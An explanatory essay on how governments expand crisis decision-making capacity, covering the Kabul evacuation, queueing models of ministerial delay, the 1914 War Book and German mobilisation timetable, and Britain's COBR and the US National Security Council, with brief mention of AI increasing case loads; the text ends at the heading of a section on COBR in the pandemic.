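# How governments expand their capacity to decide in a crisis, and whether they could keep pace with AI

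## What limits the number of decisions a government can make

Governments settle most matters slowly, working on many at once. Most of the work happens in departments, which are permanent organisations, such as a health or defence ministry, each headed by a minister. Their civil servants apply standing rules, and the minister sees only a fraction of what they do. Matters that cross departments, or carry large political or financial risk, go up to the cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that a prime minister or president chairs. The cabinet's secretariat, a group of officials, prepares its agenda, records ministers' decisions and checks that departments carry them out.

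A crisis strains this arrangement because it sends many urgent matters upward at once. *Policy making in a crisis*, from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, defines crises as emergencies that have grown until they overwhelm existing systems. They run up against the government's decision bandwidth, which is the number of consequential decisions it can understand, make and see carried out in a given time, at acceptable quality. Decisions that ministers announce but nobody carries out do not count, nor do decisions that ministers make without understanding what they involve.

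### One decision, from notice to check

A government decision passes through five steps. Someone notices an issue that needs a decision, someone works out what it means, a person with authority chooses, orders go to the people who must act, and someone checks that they acted. The step with the least capacity, the bottleneck, limits how many decisions the government can make. Adding staff to earlier steps only increases the backlog at the bottleneck.

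In the British evacuation from Kabul in August 2021, all five steps jammed within about a week. The Taliban took the city on 15 August, and British evacuation of civilians ended on 26 August. Raphael Marshall, then a junior official at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (the Foreign Office), spent five days on the team for Afghans who were in danger because of their links with Britain or the West but did not qualify under the scheme for people the UK had employed directly. He later described the work to a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence submitted by Raphael Marshall (AFG0038)*. Suppose, to follow one application through his account, that an Afghan judge emailed to ask for a place on a flight.

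Someone first had to read the email. Between 21 and 25 August, the team's inbox usually held more than 5,000 unread messages, some from the start of the month. On the afternoon of Saturday 21 August, Marshall was the only person working through them. An automatic reply told senders that the office had logged their request, which was usually untrue. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Missing in action* (2022) also reports more than 40,000 phone calls, and at least six crisis inboxes in the Foreign Office alone. Staff forwarded messages from one inbox to another, where they waited again.

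An official who opened an email had to understand it and, usually, enter it in a spreadsheet. Marshall believed that nobody on the team had studied Afghanistan or worked on it before. Some summaries failed to distinguish a leading women's rights activist from someone who had once attended a gender-empowerment workshop, and the colleagues who later ranked the cases relied mainly on the summaries.

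The team had three criteria for choosing applicants: vulnerability, support for British objectives, and a vaguely worded "significance". Most applicants met the first two. Nobody had told the team whether a judge should rank above a commando or a former base guard. Towards the end, officials referred exceptional cases to the Foreign Secretary, Dominic Raab. By Marshall's account, Raab took several hours to engage with them and then asked to see all the cases in a well-presented table.

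If the judge's name did reach the list, orders still had to follow. The team gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, a single list of about a thousand names for security checks on Monday evening. Sending shorter lists from Saturday onwards would have let the checks start earlier. The soldiers whose job was to email travel documents had only one computer between eight of them until Sunday afternoon, which Marshall thinks caused a delay of about 12 hours.

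The checks on these decisions also failed. On Tuesday morning the soldiers stopped calling people to the airport because they had to count how many they had already called. The Ministry of Defence, which ran the airlift, had wanted that figure on Monday but had not got it. According to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, senior officials could not usefully review the team's choices because they saw only the cases it had picked and not the far larger number it had rejected. But more checking takes time, and the Institute for Government warns that when meetings and reports multiply, teams can end up working on those instead of the response.

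Marshall was a junior official, but the committee also heard from a more senior one and found both accounts "highly credible", since they agreed with each other and with what members of parliament had experienced. James Landale, the BBC's diplomatic correspondent, reported that a source close to Raab disputed the diagnosis, saying the major difficulty had been verifying identities and securing safe passage, not the speed of decisions. Marshall partly agrees. He estimates that 75,000 to 150,000 people applied, including dependants, and that Britain could never have flown out more than 1–5% of them. If the airport gate was the bottleneck, faster reading in London would have changed who escaped but not how many. But he also believes that most of the people who received visas from 23 August onwards never got through the gate, so some seats may have gone empty, and earlier calls might have filled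 them. The bottleneck probably moved during the week, from the inbox to the computers to the security checks to the gate.

### Why so much waits for a few people

A government can hire more people to read incoming information, but it is harder to expand the attention of its leaders. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload*, 2015). The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner built a theory of government on the same idea. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they argue that policymakers rarely lack information, because agencies, lobbies, think tanks and citizens send them plenty, and that the difficulty is sorting it. Attention to one problem also leaves less room on the agenda for others, so a warning that would prompt action in a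 quiet month may not in a busy one.

Institutions soften this by working in parallel, with each department or committee handling its own subject, but this stops near the top. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, describe political leaders as juggling many topics while attending to them "in a one-at-a-time manner". Jonathan Lewallen, on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics (2026), uses the term "serial shift" for the move from handling many issues at once to considering the single one up for decision.

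In the same article, Jones and Baumgartner sort the costs of deciding into four kinds, which fit the five steps fairly well. Cognitive costs arise when people do not know that they have something to decide. Information costs are the costs of finding out what they need to know. Decision costs are those of reaching agreement, and transaction costs are those of making sure afterward that everyone complies. Jones and Baumgartner hold that in advanced democracies, decision costs heavily outweigh transaction costs. That is plausible for laws and budgets, which are their subject, but in Kabul much of the trouble came before and after the choice.

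### How delay grows as a decision-maker fills up

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, puts rough numbers on an overloaded leader. Suppose that one person can settle μ matters a day on average (the capacity) and that λ new matters arrive each day. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives the average time that a matter spends in the system, from its arrival until the decision:

average time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

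*M/M/1 Model*, a teaching note from the National University of Singapore, lists the formula's assumptions. Matters arrive at random and independently of one another, a single decision-maker handles them, and any number can wait. The time each matter takes is also random and follows an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The formula holds only while the arrival rate stays below capacity.

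Take a minister who can settle 10 matters a day.

| New matters a day | Share of the minister's time in use | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number of open matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 11 | 100% | no stable average | grows by about 1 a day |

In every row, a decision takes a tenth of a day on average, and the rest of the time is waiting. Delay appears well before the minister runs out of hours because arrivals are uneven. The minister cannot save an idle hour on a quiet morning for a crowded afternoon, and has fewer idle hours in which to catch up as the workload nears capacity. If matters came at regular intervals and each took the same time, none would wait unless more than 10 arrived a day. At 11 a day, the minister never catches up. After a month about 30 matters are open, and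 a new one waits three days if the minister takes them in order of arrival.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question pressing because it can suddenly increase the number of cases a government has to handle. Japan's privacy regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in all of September 2026 and 830 in the first half of October, a rise from about ten a day to more than fifty, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, links many of the attacks to AI tools. People do not think or confer any faster when cases increase, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

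The model is a poor guide to how many days a given request will take, because real ministers depart from it in several ways. Its figures are long-run averages that take a very long time to emerge near full load, so the ten-day delay applies to a minister who has been that busy for years, not for a fortnight. In a crisis, matters also arrive in clumps, like the thousand names that reached the Home Office together, which lengthens the wait at any given average rate. Ministers take urgent matters first, which shortens the wait for those and lengthens it for the others. And many matters lapse, as in Kabul, where the backlog stopped growing because the flights stopped. The shape of the curve still holds, so a leader whose time looks fully and efficiently used has almost no room for unexpected matters.

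### Galbraith's four remedies

A government can change either quantity in the formula: the minister's capacity or the number of matters that arrive. With 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 matters a day to 11 cuts the average time from two days to two-thirds of a day. Sending the minister one fewer matter a day has the same effect.

Jay Galbraith, an American organisation theorist, made a similar division without using a queue. His article *Organization Design* (1974) treats an organisation as a processor of information and starts from Simon's work on the limits of human thinking. The more uncertain a task is, the less of it people can plan beforehand, and the more information they must exchange while doing it to maintain the same standard. Organisations write rules for the cases they foresee and refer the exceptions up the hierarchy. This works while exceptions are few, but when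 uncertainty rises they multiply and overload the people at the top.

Galbraith described four ways an organisation can avoid having more information to process than it can handle. Two reduce the amount anyone must process. The organisation can create slack, meaning later deadlines, larger stocks or spare staff, so that fewer things need close adjustment; a health service with empty beds does not have to decide every hour which patient gets the next one. It can also set up self-contained tasks, giving one unit the people, money and authority for a whole job so that the unit seldom has to consult others. The other two increase the amount the organisation can handle. It can improve its information systems, using computers or assistants to bring decision-makers more of what they need, and it can create lateral links, which let people in different departments settle matters directly with each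 other.

He also warned that an organisation that chooses none of the four gets slack anyway, in the form of worse performance. This fits Kabul well, because the Foreign Office left thousands of emails unread without anyone deciding to.

Later theorists have objected that relations between people and between departments matter as well as uncertainty. Marshall's evidence supports them. On the Monday of the evacuation, the Ministry of Defence had its own, much shorter list of names ready, and a Foreign Office colleague asked Marshall to recommend names for removal. Faced with a possible veto, the ministry decided not to send the list over. The two officials had a lateral link, since they were on the phone to each other, but it was not enough to get the list sent.

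The practical methods that governments use in a crisis fit Galbraith's scheme loosely.

| Method | What it does to the queue | Nearest remedy in Galbraith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide earlier | Fewer matters need a fresh decision during the crisis | Slack, and the written rules that come before the four remedies |
| Decide with fewer people | Each decision takes less time to agree | Self-contained task, with a small group in charge of the whole |
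| Delegate | Matters go to many decision-makers instead of one | Self-contained tasks |
| Add people | More capacity to notice, understand and check | Information systems, or lateral links where the newcomers connect departments |
| Add tools | More capacity to notice and understand | Information systems |

Delegation looks like the most powerful of these in theory. If 9.5 matters a day are split at random between two ministers who can each settle 10 a day, instead of all going to one, the average time from a matter's arrival to its decision falls from two days to about a fifth of a day. This assumes that the matters are unrelated. If they are related, the two ministers must spend part of their time keeping their decisions consistent, which is known as coordination overhead.

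Adding people or tools mostly helps a government prepare decisions and carry them out. Where the bottleneck is the choice itself, better analysis can just give the same tired minister more good submissions to read.

### Speed, volume and quality

Bandwidth combines speed, volume and quality, which can change separately. Speed is the time from notice to action, volume is the number of decisions in a given period, and quality is how good those decisions are. In the minister's table, going from 8 to 9.9 matters a day raises volume by about a quarter but makes each decision take twenty times as long. The single list of a thousand names in Kabul also slowed decisions, without increasing the total number of names.

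Quality is the easiest to give up, since a minister can always settle more matters by reading less about each. But this may not save time. Suppose the minister facing 9.5 new matters a day skims the papers and so settles 12 a day instead of 10. The average time to settle a matter drops from two days to less than half a day. But if skimming makes one decision in five go wrong and come back, the total load rises to almost 11.9 matters a day, and the average matter takes ten days to settle for good, five times as long as when the minister read properly.

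In government, the errors often cost money. During the pandemic, the UK set up the Bounce Back Loan scheme for businesses within two weeks of the first proposal, after critics had complained that an earlier loan scheme was too slow. Officials did not produce a fraud and risk assessment until the loans were going out. The Institute for Government cites a government estimate that this omission cost between £3.3 billion and £7.7 billion. The estimate does not account for how many sound firms would have failed while waiting for a more careful scheme, so it cannot show whether the speed was worth the cost.

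## Making decisions before the crisis arrives

A government can reduce the number of decisions ministers must make during a crisis by making some of them in advance. Officials plan what each department should do in response to a possible event, and ministers approve the plan while they have time to read it. If the event happens, ministers make one decision about whether to start the plan, instead of deciding on each part.

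### How to write a response in advance

Writing such a plan takes six steps. Government Communications, the British civil service's network of press and publicity staff, publishes an operating model for emergencies that illustrates them.

1. Name the event. The model has three levels: "significant" emergencies such as local flooding, "serious" ones such as terrorist attacks, and "catastrophic" ones such as a deadly pandemic or a nationwide power failure.
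2. Set the trigger, a condition fixed beforehand that starts the agreed response without a fresh decision on whether to act. The model is loose here. Senior communications officials choose the level, using their own judgement and advice from the unit that supports COBR, the government's crisis committee.
3. Assign the authority. In a significant emergency, the communications director of the department in charge commands the response. In a catastrophic one, the head of Government Communications takes operational command.
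4. Draft the orders. The model sets the size of six teams, 46 people in all for a serious emergency and 95 for a catastrophic one, and lists the documents they must produce. Officials also arrange contracts and emergency access to offices and computer systems.
5. Rehearse. Departments test the plan together, partly so that their staff get to know one another.
6. Revise. Officials change the plan after exercises and real emergencies.

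This plan settles who will do the work, but the government still has to decide what to tell the public. Plans vary widely in how much they leave open. A checklist gives the steps, but someone must still decide whether and when to take them. A plan that delegates authority in advance names who may decide and sets limits on their choice, but doesn't specify the action.

An automatic rule leaves no decision to make when the crisis comes. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers, which halt trading temporarily when prices fall by a set percentage, so nobody has to judge whether the fall is a panic. The rule suits a market because everyone can see the price index and a mistaken halt does limited damage before trading resumes. Few matters that reach a cabinet have both features.

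A conditional commitment is a promise to act if someone else does something. On 2 August 1914, two days before Britain entered the First World War, its government promised France that the British fleet would protect French coasts and shipping if the German fleet came out to attack them. A leader can still break such a promise, but not without consequences. Such a promise can also alarm the other side. Russia had said that it would mobilise (call up its army for war) if Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia. Moltke (1914), the German chief of staff, wrote in his memorandum *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* that Russia's intervention made a local quarrel menacing.

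Some commitments only require the parties to notify or consult each other. In 1912 Britain and France agreed that if either had grave reason to expect an attack, they would discuss whether to act together, which left the decision itself until the crisis came. Most reporting rules for AI also leave the response undecided. The European Union's code of practice and laws in California and New York set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents. These deadlines can bring the news to officials sooner, but officials still have to decide what to do, and those decisions have to wait behind earlier ones.

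### The British War Book

The fullest early example of a pre-decided response is the War Book, which Britain used to move its departments from peace to war in the summer of 1914. *Naval Operations* (Corbett, 1920), the official history of the war at sea, describes how officials compiled it. In January 1911 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, set up a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body that advised the cabinet on defence. Senior officials from nine departments, including the Post Office and the customs board as well as the army and navy, worked on the book for three and a half years.

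Each department had a chapter, and all the chapters followed the same plan. A reader could see at a glance what the department had to do at each stage, what other departments would do at the same time, and how each message would travel. The clerks also prepared the messages, sorting thousands of telegrams by priority so that the wires would not jam, putting letters in addressed envelopes, and having proclamations printed or set in type. The King never travelled without the papers that needed his immediate signature.

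The committee had more trouble deciding when precautions should start than drawing up the orders. Diplomats want to put off any visible preparation for war because it can wreck negotiations, while soldiers and sailors want to start early because a few hours' delay can be dangerous. The committee looked for useful measures that would not excite the public and found almost none, except in the navy, whose movements were easier to hide. So it let the navy take its traditional precautions without waiting. For everyone else, the precautionary stage would begin when the Foreign Office advised the cabinet that relations with a foreign power were strained.

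This was a matter of judgement, as there was nothing to measure. In a colonial defence scheme in the National Archives, the same stage begins when relations are so strained that precautions are desirable "in the opinion of His Majesty's Government". But the scale of the response could vary. The Admiralty, the navy's headquarters, had one code word for purely defensive naval measures, a second for every preparation short of full mobilisation, and another for doing everything at once in an extreme emergency.

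Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July 1914. These are the main British naval orders that followed, as Corbett dates them.

| Date | Order | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 July, 4 p.m. | The main fleet stays together at Portland, on the south coast | Admiralty |
| 28 July, 5 p.m. | The main fleet sails next morning for Scapa Flow, its war station off northern Scotland | Admiralty |
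| 29 July, afternoon | Warning Telegram: the precautionary stage begins | Cabinet |
| 1 August, 2.15 p.m. | Naval mobilisation begins | Admiralty |
| 2 August, 1.25 a.m. | The naval reserves report for duty | Admiralty; the cabinet approved it later that day |
| 4 August, 11 p.m. | War Telegram | Cabinet, by an ultimatum to Germany that expired at that hour |

The cabinet's decision of 29 July set off many others. Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), recalls in *The World Crisis* (1923) that crews cleared the naval harbours, guards went to the bridges, officials boarded and searched steamers, and watchers lined the coasts. The governor of Hong Kong got his order to adopt the precautionary stage on the same day, according to a list headed *Code and Cypher Telegrams from Secretary of State*; ministers did not have to think about Hong Kong for this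 to happen.

The Foreign Office never gave the notice that was supposed to trigger the precautionary stage, because it still had some hope that Russia and Austria-Hungary would settle matters between themselves. Churchill pressed the cabinet to start the stage anyway, and it agreed. The Admiralty then held back steps it could not keep secret. It prepared the service that inspected ships entering port but did not start it, and it left steamers on their usual routes. Because the plan came in separable parts, the government could start it without the notice and leave some of it out.

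It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the War Book. Corbett's history appeared under the direction of the historical section of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body that had produced the War Book, and Churchill was praising preparations made in large part by his own department. Luck also played a part. In March the government had announced a test mobilisation for July in place of the usual manoeuvres, so the fleet had assembled just before the crisis. It was due to disperse on the morning of 27 July, and the order to stay together went out the afternoon before. But the sequence of orders is good evidence for the narrower claim that departments acted within hours of a decision, without returning to ministers for each step.

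The planners also left gaps, and ministers put off one decision even though a plan was ready. Committees on the railways, the press and the rerouting of merchant ships had not reported by June 1914. Three months before the war, another committee had worked out a complete scheme of state insurance for ships in wartime, but the government judged it too controversial to adopt at once and held it up for further study.

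A plan can also leave out considerations that matter. The navy had decided in advance that, for the first three months of a war, shipyards should concentrate on vessels they could finish within six months. The plan covered ships under construction for foreign governments, including two battleships for Turkey. On 31 July Churchill sent written orders to put guards on the completed battleship and keep its Turkish crew off. Critics later blamed the seizure for helping to bring Turkey into the war against Britain. Churchill answered that Turkey and Germany had been negotiating an alliance since 24 July and signed it on 2 August. He may be right, but he learned of those talks only afterwards. The decision was sound from a naval point of view, but the shipbuilding plan did not cover the diplomatic consequences.

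### The German timetable

Germany had planned its mobilisation at least as carefully, but its plan left its leaders fewer options. The General Staff, the army's planning body, expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) describes the plan that Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, wrote in 1905. The army would go round the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilising, and then turn east against Russia. Schlieffen fixed each day's destinations in advance but never worked out the eastern campaign.

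Schlieffen based his plan on Russia's weakness in 1905, after a lost war and a revolution. By about 1910, German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilise faster, which left Germany less time to beat France. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, changed the plan to avoid invading the Netherlands, and the narrower route meant the army had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège at the very start. In 1913 he also dropped the alternative plan for sending most of the army east, which left Germany with no plan for fighting Russia without first fighting France.

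On 1 August 1914, Emperor Wilhelm II told Moltke to march the whole army east, because a misleading telegram from London had led him to believe that Britain would keep France neutral. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the arrangements had taken a year. Each army corps needed 6,010 railway wagons in 280 trains.

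Moltke's answer has been disputed ever since. Hermann von Staab, who had run the General Staff's railway department, was outraged when he learned of it after the war, and in 1925 he published a book arguing that he could have moved a million men east in ten days. HistoryNet adds that a full eastern plan was available, but Stein's account of its cancellation in 1913 is more reliable. Staab was defending his department's reputation, and even if he was right about the trains, the armies would have arrived in the east without a current plan for what to do there.

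If so, Germany lost the option in 1913, during a routine peacetime revision. Stein stresses that the army did not impose its plans on the politicians, who explicitly approved them. The emperor's question suggests that he himself had not understood what the change meant. Someone should have had the job of telling him each year which wars Germany could still stay out of.

Historians disagree about whether the timetable caused the war. A. J. P. Taylor called the outbreak "war by timetable", meaning that railway schedules forced it on the statesmen. Ham points out in *War by train timetable* that trains already on their way were difficult to stop, though not technically impossible. Marc Trachtenberg also doubts Taylor's view in *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues. He finds that governments paid astonishingly little attention to what a settlement might look like,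 so it is hard to argue that railway schedules cut short a promising negotiation. He adds that the danger of war itself pushed states to compromise, so military steps and diplomacy were never separate. In reply, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. If Copeland is right, a more flexible timetable would have changed little.

A reader might object that better drafting alone does not explain the contrast with Britain, and the geography supports that caution.

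Britain could send its fleet to sea without entering anyone's territory, whereas Germany's plan depended on speed and began with an invasion. Germany also had a precautionary stage, but on 31 July its chancellor told the British ambassador that mobilisation would follow almost immediately. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* (German History in Documents and Images, 1914) puts the existing plans into force and sets 2 August as the first day of mobilisation. German troops were in Belgium by 4 August, and the plan had no natural point between the order and the invasion for ministers to stop and reconsider.

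### When the event is not the one in the plan

The usual objection to planning ahead is that real crises are new, so the plan will be for the wrong one. Britain's pandemic planning before Covid-19, for example, centred on influenza. The problem can arise even when planners know the place and the enemy, as it did with the defences of the Humber, an estuary on England's east coast. Corbett relates that the army designed guns to meet an attack by cruisers and a small landing force. By the time it had prepared the estimates, newer battleships had made the older ones expendable, and Germany might risk those against the coast. The designers started again, and work on the new heavy guns had not begun when war broke out.

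At Scapa Flow, too, the technology changed faster than the committees could revise their plans. The Admiralty had thought the anchorage was beyond the range of submarines, but by the end of 1913 submarines could reach it. When the main fleet arrived, officials were still arguing over the cost of protecting the anchorage, which had only some local artillery.

Defenders of planning reply that the contacts and powers it creates are useful even when the forecast is wrong. The navy's minesweepers support this view, though not conclusively. In 1911 the navy began to organise a reserve of hired fishing trawlers and their crews, and during a crisis in 1913 the officer in charge could promise 82 boats at once. Nobody foresaw how many the war would need. After it broke out, the navy took up scores of trawlers, drifters and yachts to hunt submarines as well as sweep mines, and Corbett calls the small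 pre-war scheme the germ of that organisation. However, a country with a large fishing fleet might have improvised something similar without the scheme.

The War Book itself carried over well because most of its measures, such as guarding bridges or censoring cables, did not depend on who the enemy was or how the quarrel had started. Its first stage referred only to strained relations with "a certain Power or Powers". Schlieffen's plan depended on a particular enemy and cause of war, and on how fast Russia could mobilise. Planners who cannot predict a crisis can still prepare the measures that many crises would require. They can keep more specific plans separate so that ministers can leave them out.

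## Running a standing crisis centre

In 1914, ministers still had to meet and agree to start the War Book. A standing crisis centre is a permanent unit that prepares such meetings. Its staff watch for emergencies around the clock, gather what each department knows, get the right people into one room and follow up on what they agree. It helps most in the first hours, which officials might otherwise spend finding out who is in charge. A centre does not add ministers, though, and many of its rules exist to ration their time.

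Britain's crisis centre is the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, known as COBR or COBRA. In early 1972 a miners' strike ran down coal stocks at power stations and caused power cuts across the country. The government then reviewed its emergency arrangements and, according to the Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)*, developed the emergency situation centre that became COBR. People now use the name for the rooms, the committee that meets in them and the whole response officials organise from there. A permanent staff, the COBR Unit, works in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet.

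### From a pipeline fire to a meeting of ministers

*The Amber Book* (2025), the UK central government's crisis handbook, sets out the current procedure. It describes how a response should run, and officials may adapt it. Suppose a fire closes a major fuel pipeline, which is one of the handbook's examples of a crisis that comes without warning.

At first, the local fire service, police and council manage the emergency together, and most emergencies are handled entirely at this level. If filling stations in several regions start to run out of fuel, a lead government department takes charge of the national response. The Cabinet Office keeps a list of which department leads on which risk, so it would already be clear that the energy ministry was responsible. The ministry would use its own staff to gather reports, write a plan and coordinate the other departments.

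COBR is the third level. Officials turn to it when the consequences spread across several sectors, when the lead department can no longer coordinate everyone involved, or when the event differs greatly from anything in the plans. In this example, that might happen when ambulances, buses and food lorries all need the same diesel. The Cabinet Office may learn of the problem from the energy ministry, from its own watchkeepers, who monitor news and other open sources day and night, or from fuel stocks crossing a threshold in a plan. Its officials assess the situation and, with the lead department, advise the Prime Minister's Office, which decides whether to activate COBR. When in doubt, the advice is to activate it and stand it down later if necessary.

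COBR has no fixed membership. Attendance depends on the agenda, and attendees should have the authority to commit their department's resources at short notice. The prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's minister chairs it and must act for the whole government, which is hard for a minister whose own department may be part of the problem. A senior civil servant, the crisis senior responsible owner, advises the chair and oversees the response. If it is unclear who that should be, the cabinet secretary, Britain's top civil servant, fills the role until they appoint someone. Officials can also start without ministers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the cabinet secretary, Richard Wilson, chaired COBR until ministers could get there.

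Everyone at a crisis meeting should be working from the same facts. During the 2007 floods, the Environment Agency, the Cabinet Office and other departments gave conflicting figures, according to *Learning lessons from the 2007 floods* by RUSI, a London defence think tank. COBR's staff now compile a Commonly Recognised Information Picture, a single summary of the facts, trends, main decisions so far and decisions coming up. Their job also includes challenging a department whose report looks wrong. The National Situation Centre, which the government set up in 2021, supplies data. The BBC's *What happens inside the government's crisis room* describes one of the centre's products, a map of vulnerable people that draws on energy companies' lists of customers to reconnect first after a power cut.

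From the second day, the work follows a daily cycle. With an 8 a.m. start, the handbook's sample timetable looks like this.

| Time | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 8 a.m. | COBR's staff meet |
| 9 a.m. | Departments send in reports |
| 10 a.m. | Staff issue the information picture |
| 11 a.m. | Senior officials meet |
| 1 p.m. | Departments send updated reports |
| 2 p.m. | Staff issue a new picture |
| 3 p.m. | Ministers meet |

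On this timetable ministers meet once a day. If a fuel depot fails at 1.30 p.m., it is too late to include in the written reports, and unless someone raises it at that day's meeting, ministers won't discuss it until 3 p.m. the next day. The timetable works only if officials settle most issues themselves. At their own meeting, officials pick out the issues that need ministers. COBR's policy staff send back questions that departments should resolve, and the senior responsible owner can make interim decisions.

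When a crisis raises scientific questions, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) typically meets before COBR, and the government's chief scientific adviser presents its advice to COBR. SAGE does not decide policy, and its advice does not cover economics or secret intelligence, so ministers have to weigh those separately. The chief scientific adviser can also convene SAGE early, as happened in 2024 over bird flu in American livestock.

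Decisions that ministers make at COBR bind the whole government, because COBR is formally a cabinet committee. If they want army drivers to deliver fuel, for example, and a defence minister in the room agrees, nobody has to send a separate ministerial request. The energy ministry must still put in writing what it needs and agree to pay. Staff often show the agreed actions on a screen during the meeting and send them out soon afterwards.

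The procedure is loosest on checking that decisions are carried out. Ministers must make sure their own departments act on them, but they report back to colleagues only "if needed". If someone notices that a decision is blocked, the senior responsible owner can raise it with the department's top civil servant.

### Handing the crisis on

COBR should normally run for no more than three to four weeks. The UK government warns that longer use leaves fewer COBR staff and less "senior decision-making bandwidth" for the next emergency, and takes people away from watching for it. So the senior responsible owner should work out early what would justify standing COBR down, and ministers should, where possible, agree to do so at a final meeting.

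Usually the lead department then takes the problem back, though a different department may lead the recovery. For example, the environment ministry, Defra, leads the response to serious floods, but the local government ministry leads the recovery. The first department must tell the second what the response was trying to achieve, what has happened and what should come next, and the two agree on a handover date. The second department should have started work well before then.

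The choice of lead ministry can also become unclear during a crisis. If the fuel shortage caused riots, the energy ministry would no longer be the obvious one to lead, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the response until the Prime Minister's Office named a new lead. A second, unrelated emergency would get its own response structure, but many of the same ministers would probably have to attend meetings for both.

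### The National Security Council

The United States has a comparable body for foreign and military matters, the National Security Council, with more layers. The National Security Act of 1947 created it to advise the president on how domestic, foreign and military policy should fit together. The president chairs it and makes the decisions. Unlike British ministers at COBR, its members cannot bind the government by agreeing among themselves.

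Most of the work happens in three tiers of committees below the president, which the administration of George H. W. Bush set up in 1989 and later presidents have largely kept, under varying names. In the lowest tier, committees of working-level officials from the departments each cover a region or subject. Questions they cannot settle go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, which also does much of the day-to-day management of crises. Above it is the Principals Committee, where the heads of the departments meet, usually without the president and with the national security adviser as chair. Each tier saves time for the one above, but a disputed question may go through three rounds of discussion before it reaches the president, the only person who can decide it.

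The council's staff prepare and follow up on these meetings. They also run the White House Situation Room, a round-the-clock watch centre that John F. Kennedy set up in 1961. The size of the staff has depended heavily on the president. There were about 20 in the early years and about 400 under Barack Obama, counting technical and support staff. Congress capped the policy staff at 200 in 2016, and by 2020 Donald Trump's adviser Robert O'Brien had cut that group to just over 100. Under Joe Biden the total rose above 300 again.

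In May 2025 Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state and acting national security adviser, put more than 100 National Security Council staff on leave. Press reports of the intended size ranged from a few dozen people to about half the previous number. These counts are hard to compare because some cover only policy staff, many of whom are on loan from departments.

People who favour a small staff reasonably argue that a large one duplicates the departments' work and ends up trying to run them. But somebody still has to compare the departments' reports and notice when they contradict each other. With a smaller staff, more of that work falls to the principals or goes undone. Rubio's two jobs posed the same problem as having the lead department's minister chair COBR, because the person who should weigh the departments' views fairly also headed one of them.

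### Coordinating departments or running the response

A crisis centre can coordinate departments and leave them to act, or it can direct the response itself. The British handbook allows for both but reserves direction by COBR for the most severe and complex emergencies. In ordinary crises, coordination has a clear advantage because the departments already have the experts, budgets, contacts and most of the legal powers. Officials at the energy ministry, for example, know whom to call at the fuel companies. A centre that took over their work would need people with the same knowledge and would also take on the ministry's pending work.

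The case for putting one department in the lead is weaker when a crisis hits many sectors at once, because no department can give orders to the others and the lead department may be slow to admit that it is failing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system and put the Cabinet Office in charge of them. The government kept lead departments but gave the Cabinet Office a leadership role alongside them, as Markson (2025) reports in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*.

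This compromise leaves an overlap in accountability. Under the handbook, the lead department, through its minister, and the "lead minister", who may be the prime minister, both answer to parliament for the government's collective response. When the two ministers are different people, each could reasonably expect the other to make a difficult decision.

The best-known American warning against running operations from the centre is the Iran–Contra affair. In 1985 and 1986, members of the National Security Council staff secretly helped sell arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. A presidential review board led by John Tower, a former senator, concluded in 1987 that the staff should not, as a rule, conduct operations. The secrecy and the deception of Congress make this an extreme case. A more ordinary example comes from Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011,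 who complained that White House staff telephoned commanders in the field. Such calls may get quick answers, but they leave commanders unsure whose instructions to follow.

### Two floods in one summer

The closest thing to a test of COBR came in 2007, when severe floods hit England in June and July. The government activated COBR only for the July floods. Sir Michael Pitt, who led an independent review, found the July response "better co-ordinated and more focused", a finding the Institute for Government quotes as evidence of what COBR can do. Defra, which was not a neutral witness, also told members of parliament that escalation to COBR had worked well, according to the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Minutes of Evidence*.

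The comparison is some evidence that COBR helped, but COBR was not the only difference between June and July. By July, officials had just had a month's practice. The floods also differed. June's did much of their damage in Hull and Sheffield, while July's cut off mains water to some 350,000 people in and around Gloucestershire, which made it much more obvious that several departments needed to act together. Gordon Brown also replaced Tony Blair as prime minister on 27 June, two days after the worst of the June flooding, so the first response fell during a change of government. Finally, Pitt's finding is a judgement about coordination and doesn't measure how many homes or lives COBR saved.

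Some of the problems were beyond COBR's control. According to the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Fifth Report*, most witnesses thought the local command structure worked well, but many organisations, especially councils, were unprepared for floods on this scale. Hull had held a major exercise in recent years for flooding from the sea, but this flood came from rain that overwhelmed the city's drains.

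### COBR in the pandemic

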